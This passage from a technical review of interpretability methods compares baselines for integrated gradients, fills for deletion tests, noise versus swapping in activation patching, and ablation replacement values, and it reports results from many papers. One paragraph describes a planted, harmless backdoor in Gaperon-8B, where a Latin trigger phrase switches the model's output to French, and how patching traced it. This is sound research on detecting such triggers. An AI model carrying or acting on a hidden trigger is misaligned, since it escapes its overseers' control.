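Researchers have proposed many curved paths for images. Martino and Tschiatschek describe two that are meant to avoid regions where gradients are noisy. Blur Integrated Gradients moves between heavily blurred and sharp versions of the picture, and Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the pixels with small gradients. Sturmfels and colleagues found that on a straight path from a black image, the output for the correct class rises quickly while the image is still very dark and then flattens, so most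 of the attribution comes from the images that look least like photographs.

The number of steps affects only the accuracy of the sum, so adding steps can't correct an unsuitable baseline. For the shop with a baseline of (0, 0), taking the gradient at the end of each of m equal steps gives each feature a score of 3(1 + 1/m). One step gives 6 for each, twice the true value. Twenty steps give 3.15, and 300 give 3.01. The scores should add up to 6, so the total of 6.3 at 20 steps shows that there is an error. In larger models this check can miss errors that cancel out, with one feature's score too high and another's too low. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 steps and suggest judging the gap between the actual and expected totals against the size of the output.

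### Baselines for language models

A black image is a possible photograph, but text has no obvious equivalent, because every embedding that a language model normally reads belongs to a real token. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which makes a norm of zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. They acknowledged that this embedding isn't a valid input.

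The points between the zero baseline and the actual sentence are also unrealistic. Halfway along the path, the embedding of "office" is half its normal length and matches no word. The same is true of every other token, so the model processes a sequence unlike any in its training data. Another possible baseline is the embedding of the padding token, which fills short texts out to a standard length. But models usually ignore padding during training, so they don't learn to treat it as missing information.

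*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested integrated gradients with a zero baseline on a small Llama 3.2 model, using a prompt in which the word "Columbia" makes "liberal" a more likely continuation. The gradient at the actual prompt was largest for "Columbia", but integrated gradients gave much of the credit to the first few tokens. The paper also plotted the gradients at separate points on the path from the baseline to the prompt. Near the baseline, influence was concentrated at the start of the text and fell roughly exponentially with position. Further along the path, words such as "and" often had the most influence.

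Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern near zero to attention sinks. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, and they think this effect dominates when the embeddings carry almost no information. The gradients in this part of the path were also large, so they contributed heavily to the integral. If they are right, an early token's score reflects both its role in the sentence and how the model processes nearly empty inputs.

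The diagnosis is convincing for this prompt, but this is a single example, and the claim that "Columbia" should get the most credit rests on human judgement. Liu and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on six models, removing the tokens each method ranked highest and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Integrated gradients did much worse than a single gradient multiplied by the input on some models and about equally well on others. On one translation task, it did the best of all the methods. They used only 20 steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues used for translation, so integration error may explain some of the poor results.

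One response is to train a model to represent missing text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this with the language model Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Training replaces random tokens, anywhere from none to all of them, with a special mask token, and the model has to recover the originals. The model therefore learns an embedding that means "no information at this position", which Madsen and colleagues use as the baseline for integrated gradients. They point out that ordinary language models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no such trained baseline.

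The mask token solves the problem at the baseline but not along the whole path. Madsen and colleagues say the path consists of states the model was trained on. But their training procedure either masks a token completely or leaves it alone, so an embedding halfway between the mask and "office" is still not a training input. Masking one token completely and measuring the change in output would avoid the intermediate points, and they define a token's effect this way elsewhere in their paper. However, this method takes a separate run for each token and measures only the effect of masking one token at a time.

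The mask also indicates that the position holds an unknown word, which differs from the word being absent. An analyst who wants to know the effect of deleting "not" from an instruction would therefore need a different comparison. The baseline can also be a second real prompt, such as the corrupted prompt in EAP-IG, although the points between the two prompts are still artificial.

### The search for a right default

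Several researchers have tried to find a baseline that analysts could use without making a new choice each time. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, start by rejecting the first of the original rules, that the output at the baseline should be near zero. They tested the rule on DETR, a network that returns a box and a class score for each object it finds in an image. Given a black image, DETR still returns boxes with coordinates far from zero. It is practically impossible to find one input that brings every output to zero, so an analyst explaining two outputs of the same network would need two baselines.

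Cui and Fan think the rule seemed to work because its inventors mostly tested classifiers. A classifier's final step turns its scores into probabilities that add up to one, which pushes most of them close to zero. They conclude that the analyst should choose the baseline based on the input alone and accept whatever output the model gives for it. The attribution scores then account for the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline.

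This is a sound correction to how people read the scores. The shop example supports it for a different reason, since a baseline can satisfy the rule and still leave the split undecided. But calling the rule incorrect is slightly overstated, because Sundararajan and colleagues recommended it to make the scores easier to interpret, and completeness holds without it.

Cui and Fan let the analyst choose any valid input as the baseline. To explain a single image, however, they default to all zeros, arguing that people and models both take black as the starting point for describing a picture. Zero means black only because of how computers store images. If files stored white as zero, the same argument would favour a white baseline. Many programs also rescale images before a network receives them, so that zero becomes the average colour. A black baseline would also still give the killer whale's black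 markings no credit.

FRInGe takes the opposite approach and defines the reference entirely by the output. Martino and Tschiatschek take "no information" to mean that a classifier considers every class equally likely, a principle they adopt from earlier work by Hanxiao Tan. With 1,000 classes, each would have a probability of 0.1%. Their method then works as follows:

1. Start from the network's actual prediction and plot a path to the uniform one. Taking the square root of each probability places every possible prediction on a sphere, and the path follows the shortest arc between the two points.
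2. Divide this path into waypoints.
3. Alter the image in small steps so that the network's prediction roughly follows the waypoints.
4. Add up the gradients along the way, as in integrated gradients, and reverse the sign so that the scores run from the final image to the original.

Step 3 produces the baseline image, so the analyst doesn't specify one. Many images could produce a uniform prediction, just as many combinations of price and sales produce zero revenue, and the scores depend on which one the procedure reaches. This depends on the starting image and the rules for altering it. The rules include limits on how far the image and the prediction can change in one step, a damping term, and two settings that favour smooth changes. Martino and Tschiatschek added the smoothness settings partly because invisible changes to an image can alter a prediction, which is the problem Sundararajan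 and colleagues raised with their doctored microscope.

Martino and Tschiatschek tuned these settings separately for each network and found that the results were most sensitive to the smoothness setting and to the limit on how far the image could move. Versions without smoothing did worse on most of their measures. The altered image may also stop short of a uniform prediction, and the scores then explain the change from the point where it stopped. A faster version, which only distinguishes the predicted class from all the others combined, can follow a different path and produce different scores. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that the reference prediction and the grouping of classes become "explicit design choices", and they suggest that an analyst could instead use a tie between two classes as the reference to ask why the network preferred one of them.

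In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) propose another definition of no information. They generate an image for which the network's last internal layer before the class scores is entirely zero. These images look very different across networks, which supports their view that no single image is empty for every model. They developed the image to test attribution methods, but it could also serve as a baseline for integrated gradients.

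Their definition conflicts with the one in FRInGe. When the last layer is zero, the class scores equal the network's bias terms, which are constants learned in training. If the constant for "dog" is larger than the one for "violin", the network still scores "dog" higher. The prediction is uniform only if all the constants are equal. "No information" can reasonably mean either that the network detects no features or that it has no preference between classes, and one can be true without the other.

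Each of these proposals replaces the choice of baseline with another choice. Expected gradients depends on the distribution, FRInGe on the reference prediction and the rules for altering the image, Steerling-8B on the design of the model's training, and Cui and Fan's proposal on the way computers encode images. Some are still improvements, because it is easier to debate whether background events are the right comparison than whether zero is. Sarpong and Commey conclude that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and offer a checklist for reporting the assumptions.

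### Why deletion tests cannot choose a baseline

If reasoning doesn't determine which baseline to use, an experiment might. The simplest is to see which baseline produces the most sensible picture, but this tests whether the network relies on the same features people do. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits after adding a patch in one corner whose brightness indicated the correct answer. The network relied heavily on the patch. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traced the digits and looked like a better explanation than expected gradients, which correctly highlighted the corner.

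Researchers therefore use deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring pixels first and measure how quickly the network's output falls. A fast fall suggests that the method found the pixels that matter. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first. Both tests must replace missing pixels with something, which this section calls the fill. The fill raises the same problem as the baseline, because it too has to represent missing information.

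Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 correctly classified images. Baselines of training images and uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. When they instead deleted a box around the centre of each map, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random maps, probably because most photographs have their subject in the middle. They declined to name a best baseline.

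Picard and colleagues showed that the choice of fill can determine which attribution method ranks first. They applied more than 15 methods to an image classifier, ranked them by deletion tests with 11 different fills, and found that the rankings changed substantially with the fill. They then proved that the rankings can depend on the fill even in a linear model, such as the weighted sum that Mamalakis and colleagues used.

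In the earlier example, 2a + b with a = 3 and b = 10, replacing a with zero lowers the output by 6 and replacing b with zero lowers it by 10. With a fill of zero, a good method should therefore rank b first, as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero does. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the average change is 1 for a and 0.5 for b. Only the weights matter in this case, so a should rank first, as it does with the plain gradient. Picard and colleagues proved the general result that the best methods for a fill of zero include integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, while the best for uniform noise are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

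In a linear model, replacing a feature with a fill value lowers the output by exactly the feature's integrated gradients score when the fill value is used as the baseline. Each baseline therefore ranks the features in the best possible order for a deletion test that uses it as the fill. An analyst who uses a deletion test to choose between a black and a grey baseline must first choose which of the two to use as the fill.

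Deep networks aren't linear, so matching the baseline to the fill doesn't guarantee that integrated gradients will outperform other methods. Liu and colleagues used zero for both, and integrated gradients still lost most of their comparisons. But the fill does affect the results. With a fill of zero, on the smaller of their two Gemma 3 models and a task of predicting the last word of a passage, integrated gradients scored −0.69 and the gradient multiplied by the input scored −1.56 (more negative is better). When they replaced tokens with padding instead, the two methods scored −0.81 and −0.80. On the larger Gemma 3 model, integrated gradients won the translation task with a fill of zero and lost it with padding. Their main conclusion, that their own methods usually do best, held with both fills.

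Martino and Tschiatschek found a similar pattern in images. Their insertion and deletion tests removed information by blurring, and Blur Integrated Gradients did best among the existing methods. They suggest this may be because its path also blurs the image. The same caution applies to FRInGe, because they tuned its settings partly on insertion and deletion scores.

Picard and colleagues found that rankings from insertion tests change much less with the fill than those from deletion tests, but they argue that this stability is misleading. An insertion test begins with an image made entirely of fill, and about 80% of the final score came from images that were far from normal for the network. Methods therefore score well if they quickly restore a normal-looking image, which is different from finding the pixels behind a prediction. Deletion test scores come mostly from more realistic images.

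A better fill would help. Picard and colleagues require that it remove information and leave an image that is still normal input for the network. None of the existing fills they tested did both well. Most of them, when used to fill a whole image, still led the network to predict some class confidently. Software that paints in a plausible background keeps the image realistic but can restore the deleted evidence. For example, if a network identifies huskies by the snow behind them, the software replaces deleted snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues generated an image from the network itself that balanced the two requirements better, but using it as the fill means accepting their definition of "no information".

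Another approach, used by Hooker and colleagues, is to delete the highest-scoring pixels from every image and train a new network on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this test can fail when two features carry the same information. If the original network used only the first, a good method will give a high score only to the first. But the new network can learn to use the second and perform just as well, so the test would count a correct explanation as a bad one.

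Deletion tests can still show that a method does no better than chance. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, removing a method's top-ranked tokens usually had much more effect than removing random ones, whichever method and fill were used. Deletion tests can also compare methods when the purpose of the test determines the fill. An engineer who wants to know how well a classifier will work when a camera's pixels fail and turn black should test with black pixels, and a black baseline is then reasonable for the attribution too.

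## The corrupted prompt and the replacement value in activation patching

Activation patching needs a replacement for each activation it overwrites, just as a deletion test needs a replacement for the pixels it removes. The replacement can come from a run on a different prompt or from a rule, such as setting the activation to zero. An analyst who uses two prompts must also decide how to corrupt one of them, which words to alter, and which of the two runs to patch.

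### Noise and swapping

To find where a language model recalls facts, Meng and colleagues (2022) corrupted prompts with noise. In "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", for example, the analyst adds Gaussian noise to the embedding of every token in the landmark's name. The noise usually has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, so it drowns out the original values. This works for any prompt in which the analyst can identify the key words.

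Swapping takes more preparation than adding noise because the analyst must replace the key words with related ones that take up the same number of tokens, for example "Kinkakuji Temple" for "The Eiffel Tower". The new prompt's answer, "Kyoto", serves as the wrong token in the logit difference. A noised prompt has no particular answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the wrong answer from the swapped prompt to compare the two methods.

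Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of noise and swapping, and used it to retest a well-known claim. Meng and colleagues had concluded that models recall facts in early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and is larger than GPT-2 small. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but that peak hardly stood out with swapping, whether they measured probability or logit difference. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping, depending on how many layers they restored together.

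The gap can also go the other way. On addition and subtraction problems in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than adding noise to them. On multiplication problems, the two methods gave nearly equally sharp peaks. An analyst therefore can't convert noise results into swapping results with a fixed correction.

Zhang and Nanda also compared which attention heads each method detects. Besides IOI, they used a "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. The overlaps below follow from their lists of detected heads.

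| Task and output metric | Heads found with swapping | Heads found with noise | Found with both | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, logit difference | 7 | 8 | 7 | 0.88 |
| IOI, probability | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Greater-than, logit difference | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.30 |

On IOI with the logit difference, noise and swapping give different results for one head. The results differ much more on the greater-than task, where Zhang and Nanda considered the noise results too messy to use. Four of the five heads they found there by swapping also appear in earlier studies of the task, which gives the swapping results some support. But those studies corrupted their prompts with the same swap, so they can't independently show which method is better.

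The gap on facts may arise partly because noise and swapping test different things. Swapping replaces one landmark with another, so the subject is still a landmark in some city. Heavy noise can also hide that the subject is a landmark. An MLP that helps the model recognise landmarks would then score well with noise and near zero with swapping. Zhang and Nanda don't call the noise results illusory.

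Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 145-pair comparison on a current model, so the factor of two to five still comes from the GPT-2 family. Researchers still use the noise method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it with the same strength of noise to four newer models, including Qwen and Dream, which starts from Qwen's weights but fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four showed the main effect in early-to-middle MLPs. A gradient-based score pointed to the same place, and disabling MLPs confirmed the range of layers. These checks support the location of the peak but not its height, for which noise and swapping gave different results.

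### Does noise break the mechanism?

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise does more than hide the key word, and looked for evidence in the IOI circuit. In "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", several heads detect that "John" appears twice. Four others, called S-inhibition heads, steer attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", either with noise or by changing it to "Mary".

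On 500 clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. After a swap, they worked as usual but attended to "John", the new correct answer. After noise was added, their attention was 0.26 to the original correct name and 0.21 to the other name.

This alone is weak evidence of damage. A model without information about which name is repeated should divide its attention, so the noise may have removed only what it was meant to remove. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean activations of the S-inhibition heads, which use the repetition to signal that "John" should be avoided. This raised the logit difference to 1.04 after swapping but only to 0.49 after noise, where 1 means full recovery. If the noise had only hidden the repetition, restoring these heads should have worked about as well in both cases. Zhang and Nanda speculate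 that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes.

With noise, one head's score changed from positive to negative, as if the head harmed performance. Earlier work had found that this head, in the model's first layer, helps with the task by detecting the repeated name. The head reads the noised embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared.

All of this comes from one task on a small model from 2019. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on Gaperon-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor, in which a three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the phrase first with noise, and then by replacing its tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of".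 With noise, the model produced broken text, including repeated characters and HTML tags, in 6 of the 10 cases they read.

They then restored the clean activations at the last token position, one layer at a time. Restoring layer 3 recovered 1% of the switch to French when the prompt had been corrupted with noise, and 47% when it had been corrupted with ordinary replacement words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. Kulumba and colleagues think that noise garbles the input to the heads in layers 4 to 7 so badly that the restored signal can't get through.

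Their main findings, including the dominant role of the last MLP in producing French, held with both methods. A claim about how early the signal reaches the last position would not have held with both. In their figures, noise cut the recovery at layer 3 from 47% to 1%, although they describe noise as inflating the early-layer estimates.

The analyst also chooses the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with noise only slightly weaker than usual, a model can still give the right answer. Méloux and colleagues have since tested a range of strengths.

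### Which words to alter

Many prompts contain more than one key word. In the IOI sentence, an analyst can corrupt only the second "John" or only the opening names. Zhang and Nanda tried both choices, testing each with two corruption methods (noise and swapping) and three output metrics, for six combinations per choice.

| Words altered | Name movers found, out of 3 | S-inhibition heads found, out of 4 |
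|---|---|---|
| The second "John" | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 |
| The first "John" and "Mary" | 3 in five combinations, 1 in the other | 0 |

Each choice of words mostly found the heads that the other missed, except when swapping was measured with probability in the second row.

This follows from how the circuit works. Suppose an analyst changes the opening names to "Alice and Bob" and then restores an S-inhibition head. The head still helps steer the name movers towards the second name, but that name is now "Bob", so they copy "Bob" and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" barely changes. Restoring a name mover brings back a copy of "Mary", so the name mover scores highly.

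If the analyst changes only the second "John", both original names are still in the prompt and the S-inhibition heads determine which one the model copies. Restoring one S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, whereas restoring one name mover changes only that head's own output. A few very strong heads also raise the two-standard-deviation detection threshold, which is probably why most name movers fell below it.

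The two results seem to differ because the corruptions test different things, not because the method is unreliable. Altering the second "John" shows how the model selects which name to copy, and altering the opening names shows where it handles the names themselves. Someone who already knew the circuit could have predicted both results, but an analyst who doesn't know it might try one corruption and present half of the circuit as the whole. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several corruptions.

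When adding noise to a word and swapping it give different results, the difference is harder to defend in this way. Describing noise as a comparison with an unrecognisable name doesn't explain why a helpful head would look harmful or why the S-inhibition heads would recover only half of the effect, so at least part of the difference is error.

Even a clean swap can change two things at once. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and also moves the answer from the second name in the sentence to the first. A head with a high score might therefore carry the name or its position. Heimersheim and Nanda list prompts that separate the two. In "When Mary and John went to the office, Mary gave a book to", the right answer has changed to "John" but is still the second name, so a head that carries only the position should score near zero. They suggest small changes like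 this one for exploring a model. To confirm a finished circuit, they would vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Newer models also respond differently to different corruptions. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) gave logic puzzles to five models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and phi-4 families. Each puzzle lists facts and rules, and the model writes out its reasoning step by step. To find the heads that choose the next rule, they altered the text of the rules in one set of prompts and the premise the model had just selected in another. They used further corruptions to study other decisions. The heads they found differed between decisions, although some took part in several.

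### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda use a small example to show why noising (patching corrupted activations into the clean run) and denoising (the reverse) can give different results. Components A and B feed into a third component, which produces the behaviour. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The analyst patches only A.

| How A and B combine | Direction | Output before patching | Output after patching A | Is A detected? |
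|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Noising | 1 | 0 AND 1 = 0 | Yes |
| A AND B | Denoising | 0 | 1 AND 0 = 0 | No |
| A OR B | Noising | 1 | 0 OR 1 = 1 | No |
| A OR B | Denoising | 0 | 1 OR 0 = 1 | Yes |

The same results hold for B. With AND, the model needs both components, so breaking either one stops the behaviour, but repairing only one doesn't restore it. With OR, either component is enough, so repairing one restores the behaviour, but breaking only one doesn't stop it. Noising alone therefore misses both components of an OR, and denoising alone misses both components of an AND.

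Language models contain both arrangements. A head that depends on both an earlier head's output and the current word works like an AND. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, work roughly like an OR, but they compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so noising would still reveal the original head but show only about 30% of its real effect.

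Denoising can also make one component look solely responsible for a behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already includes the head's effect. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing, so denoising misses the head, while noising finds both components.

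Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this difference to classify edges. They searched GPT-2 small for circuits by noising and by denoising, then labelled an edge AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising found it, and ADDER if both did. In an ADDER, each component contributes its own share to a sum.

To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing a second AND edge did little further damage, while removing a second ADDER edge did much more. Removing a single OR edge had almost no effect, but this was nearly guaranteed because they had chosen those edges for not responding to noising. The kinds of heads involved are more persuasive evidence for the labels. In the IOI circuit, OR edges came almost entirely from heads that do the same job, as expected of backups, while AND edges typically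 came from heads with different jobs.

Chen and colleagues recommend searching in both directions at once. For a given number of edges, the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits found by noising, and better than those found by denoising. Removing them from the model also did more damage than removing the noising circuits, which suggests that fewer backups remained. But the labels depend on cutoffs. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore kept the two circuits about the same size, a convention they did not derive from the model.

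Nguyen and colleagues patched in both directions on their newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the 30 highest-scoring heads out of 1,024 for each decision. Restoring these heads together recovered nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a premise or a rule, and corrupting them in a clean run largely removed it, so the two directions agree for these decisions.

The results of restoring and corrupting are harder to reconcile for the heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt. Restoring the top readers recovered little, and corrupting them did little harm. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that many heads read the same information and back one another up. Backups explain why corruption did little harm, but in a pure OR, where any one head is sufficient, restoring one reader would have been enough. A majority vote among many heads would fit both results, since changing a few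 votes in either direction would not change the outcome. Such a mechanism would be hard to find by patching single components in either direction.

### Ablation without a second prompt

Some behaviours have no obvious corrupted prompt. An analyst can ablate components instead, but still has to choose a value to replace each one's output. Suppose a component outputs 8 on half of the prompts and 12 on the other half, and later layers use the difference.

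| Ablation | Value the later layers receive | Assumption about a missing component |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, which they never normally see | It contributes nothing |
| Mean | 10 | It contributes its average amount on every prompt |
| Resampled | 8 or 12 at random | It behaves as it would on some other prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | The rest of the model copes with its absence as well as possible |

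Zero has no special meaning inside a transformer. In the example, it is much further from the usual values than they are from each other, so later layers may fail because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing. The mean is closer, but the component never produces it either. Resampling uses only real values, but half of the time it gives later layers the wrong information.

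Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of harm. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the component had about the prompt. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement itself, either because it makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or because it conflicts with what other components are reporting. They argue that a measure of importance should count deletion and keep spoofing as low as possible. Their method replaces the component's output with the constant

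$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)\Big]$$

where 𝒟 is the distribution of prompts for the task, M(X) is the model's normal output, M_A(X, a) is its output with component A fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are.

No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the optimal constant. This is true by definition for other constants, such as zero or the mean. It also holds for resampling, because the average damage over many random values can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes is spoofing, since that constant gives the model no more information about the prompt than the other replacements do.

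By this measure, spoofing causes most of the damage seen with the usual ablation methods. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. If they are right, about nine-tenths of a typical zero-ablation score comes from the harm done by inserting the zero.

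The choice also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a corrupted prompt that replaced all the names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation. This supports optimal ablation only to the extent that the corrupted prompt is a good standard. Li and Janson consider it imperfect because someone has to design it for each task and because it shares words with the original prompt, so a replaced activation can still reveal part of the answer.

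Optimal ablation is not training-free, because there is no formula for the best constant and Li and Janson have to fit it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. It also assigns no importance to a component that does the same thing on every prompt in the task, such as a head that signals that a name should come next. Patching between two similar prompts, mean ablation and resampling share this limit. Only zero ablation would remove the head's signal, so an analyst who wants to know everything the model needs for the task could reasonably prefer it, despite the spoofing.

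*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends using the mean. The researchers trained models whose weights are mostly zero and tested each circuit by mean-ablating everything outside it. They argued that this gives much more complete circuits than patching from a second prompt. They also listed objections that Chan and colleagues had raised in 2022: the mean can push a model off-distribution, affect its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model relies on. They accepted the mean partly because a test with resampled values was much harder for their circuits to pass.

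### Replacement values in recent tests

Several recent papers repeat their main experiment with a different replacement value, and their broad conclusions usually hold. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks on models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Removing one task's circuit of heads and MLPs by zero ablation damaged other tasks about as much as its own. Their conclusions held when they switched to mean ablation.

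*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. When the heads behind this behaviour were ablated, the model went back to ordinary addition and its accuracy on the altered sums was 0%, whether the replacement value was zero, the mean or specific to each prompt. This agreement supports the view that the behaviour depends on these heads as a group, but because accuracy can't go below 0%, the results can't show smaller differences between the methods.

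Rankings and scores are less stable. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 when the replacement value was zero, 0.69 with resampled values, 0.70 with Gaussian noise and 0.75 with the mean. A method that ablates heads in combination scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. The replacement value therefore mattered more for single-head ablation, which is poorly suited to finding backup heads.

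Zero ablation can also make the wrong heads look good. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) used mean ablation to find circuits for several languages in two Llama models, then repeated the evaluation with zero ablation, which made faithfulness more variable. On the 3-billion-parameter model, keeping only a comparison set of heads labelled "near-zero" preserved more accuracy for several languages than keeping only the circuit, although removing that set did much less harm than removing the circuit. The researchers suggest that setting all the other heads to zero may have helped by removing interference.

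Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. When they set their reasoning heads to zero, accuracy on their own puzzles collapsed, but strange activations may have caused part of the fall. Their control limits this concern, because setting the same number of random heads in the same layers to zero lowered accuracy far less.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) report the widest check of replacement values. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the symbols B and C and measured how the balance between the two shifted the model's preference between two answer words. For each of four ways of ordering the symbols, they looked for a small set of attention heads responsible for this shift. A set passed if ablating it removed at least 85% of the shift and patching in average activations from strings with the opposite balance reproduced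 at least 70% of it.

Li and colleagues tested the chosen heads with eight replacement methods. In the worst case for each ordering, ablation removed between 52% and 81% of the shift, and patching reproduced between 57% and 84%. The heads therefore mattered under every method, but for each ordering they would have fallen below the 85% threshold under at least one method. Li and colleagues kept the heads fixed, so their check doesn't show whether a search with another replacement method would have chosen the same heads.

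## Layers, token positions and the output metric

After choosing two prompts and a replacement value, an analyst must decide how much of the model to overwrite at once, at which tokens, and which output metric to use. Each choice can change where a behaviour appears to be located.

### Units

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units and moving to smaller ones. A common large unit is the residual stream after a given layer at one token position, which holds everything the model has computed for that position so far. Patching it shows how far the information has travelled by that layer, but not which component put it there. The analyst can then patch single MLPs, attention heads or neurons.

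Patching an edge is more specific still, because it changes only what one component receives from another. Suppose heads A and B both affect the output, and B reads from A. A might act only through B, or it might write to the output directly while B boosts or cancels its signal. Patching whole heads can't distinguish these cases, because both heads get a score in each. Patching only the edge from A to the output can, because it has no effect if A acts only through B.

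The claims "head A matters" and "head A acts directly on the output" need different units, so smaller units aren't more accurate versions of larger ones.

### Windows of layers

A single MLP layer often has little effect on its own, so researchers patch several neighbouring layers together and plot the result at the middle of the window. Plots of this kind were the basis for Meng and colleagues' 2022 claim about where models recall facts. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching a window with the summed effects of patching its layers one at a time. Like Meng and colleagues, they used GPT-2 XL with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric.

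| Layers patched together | Peak of the joint effect, relative to the peak of the summed single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

The single-layer effects peaked only weakly at layer 15. With other metrics and corruption methods, the joint peak was still typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons. When an analyst restores only one layer, the layers after it still add output computed partly from corrupted input, which can mask the restored signal. Restoring the whole window removes that interference. The layers may also carry out a step together that none of them can do alone.

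The probability metric can produce a gap even when layers don't interact. Suppose each of five layers adds 1 to the logit of the right answer, the other logits stay fixed, and the answer's probability starts at 1%. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 2.7%, so the five single effects add up to about 8 percentage points. Restoring all five raises it to 60%, a gain of 59 points. This can't be the whole explanation, because the joint peaks were usually higher with the logit difference too.

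Restoring a window of layers also makes the location less precise. Suppose a model needs both layer 10 and layer 14 to recall a fact. With windows of five layers, only the one from 10 to 14 contains both, so the plot peaks at layer 12, even though layer 12 plays no part. With windows of three, none contains both, so the plot has no peak. If layer 15 alone is enough, every window of ten layers that includes it scores highly, and the plot shows a plateau. A peak at layer 16 therefore means that restoring a group of layers around 16 has a large joint effect.

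Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows of several layers only when the single-layer effects are small. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* restored several layers at a time because restoring one MLP or attention layer had little effect. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read values from bar charts, used windows of two and four layers. It treated a larger effect in a wider window as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that every layer in the window does the same thing.

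Recent single-layer results also favour regions over individual layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) traced one fact through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B and found two groups of layers with distinct roles. Within each group, the effect rose and fell from layer to layer without a clear trend. The same test was uninformative on five smaller Pythia models because they gave the right answer almost no probability even on the clean prompt.

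Rewording a prompt can also move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. Results for other facts varied similarly, but those for each fact tended to fall in one region of the model, which supports a claim about that region but not about a single layer.

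### Token positions

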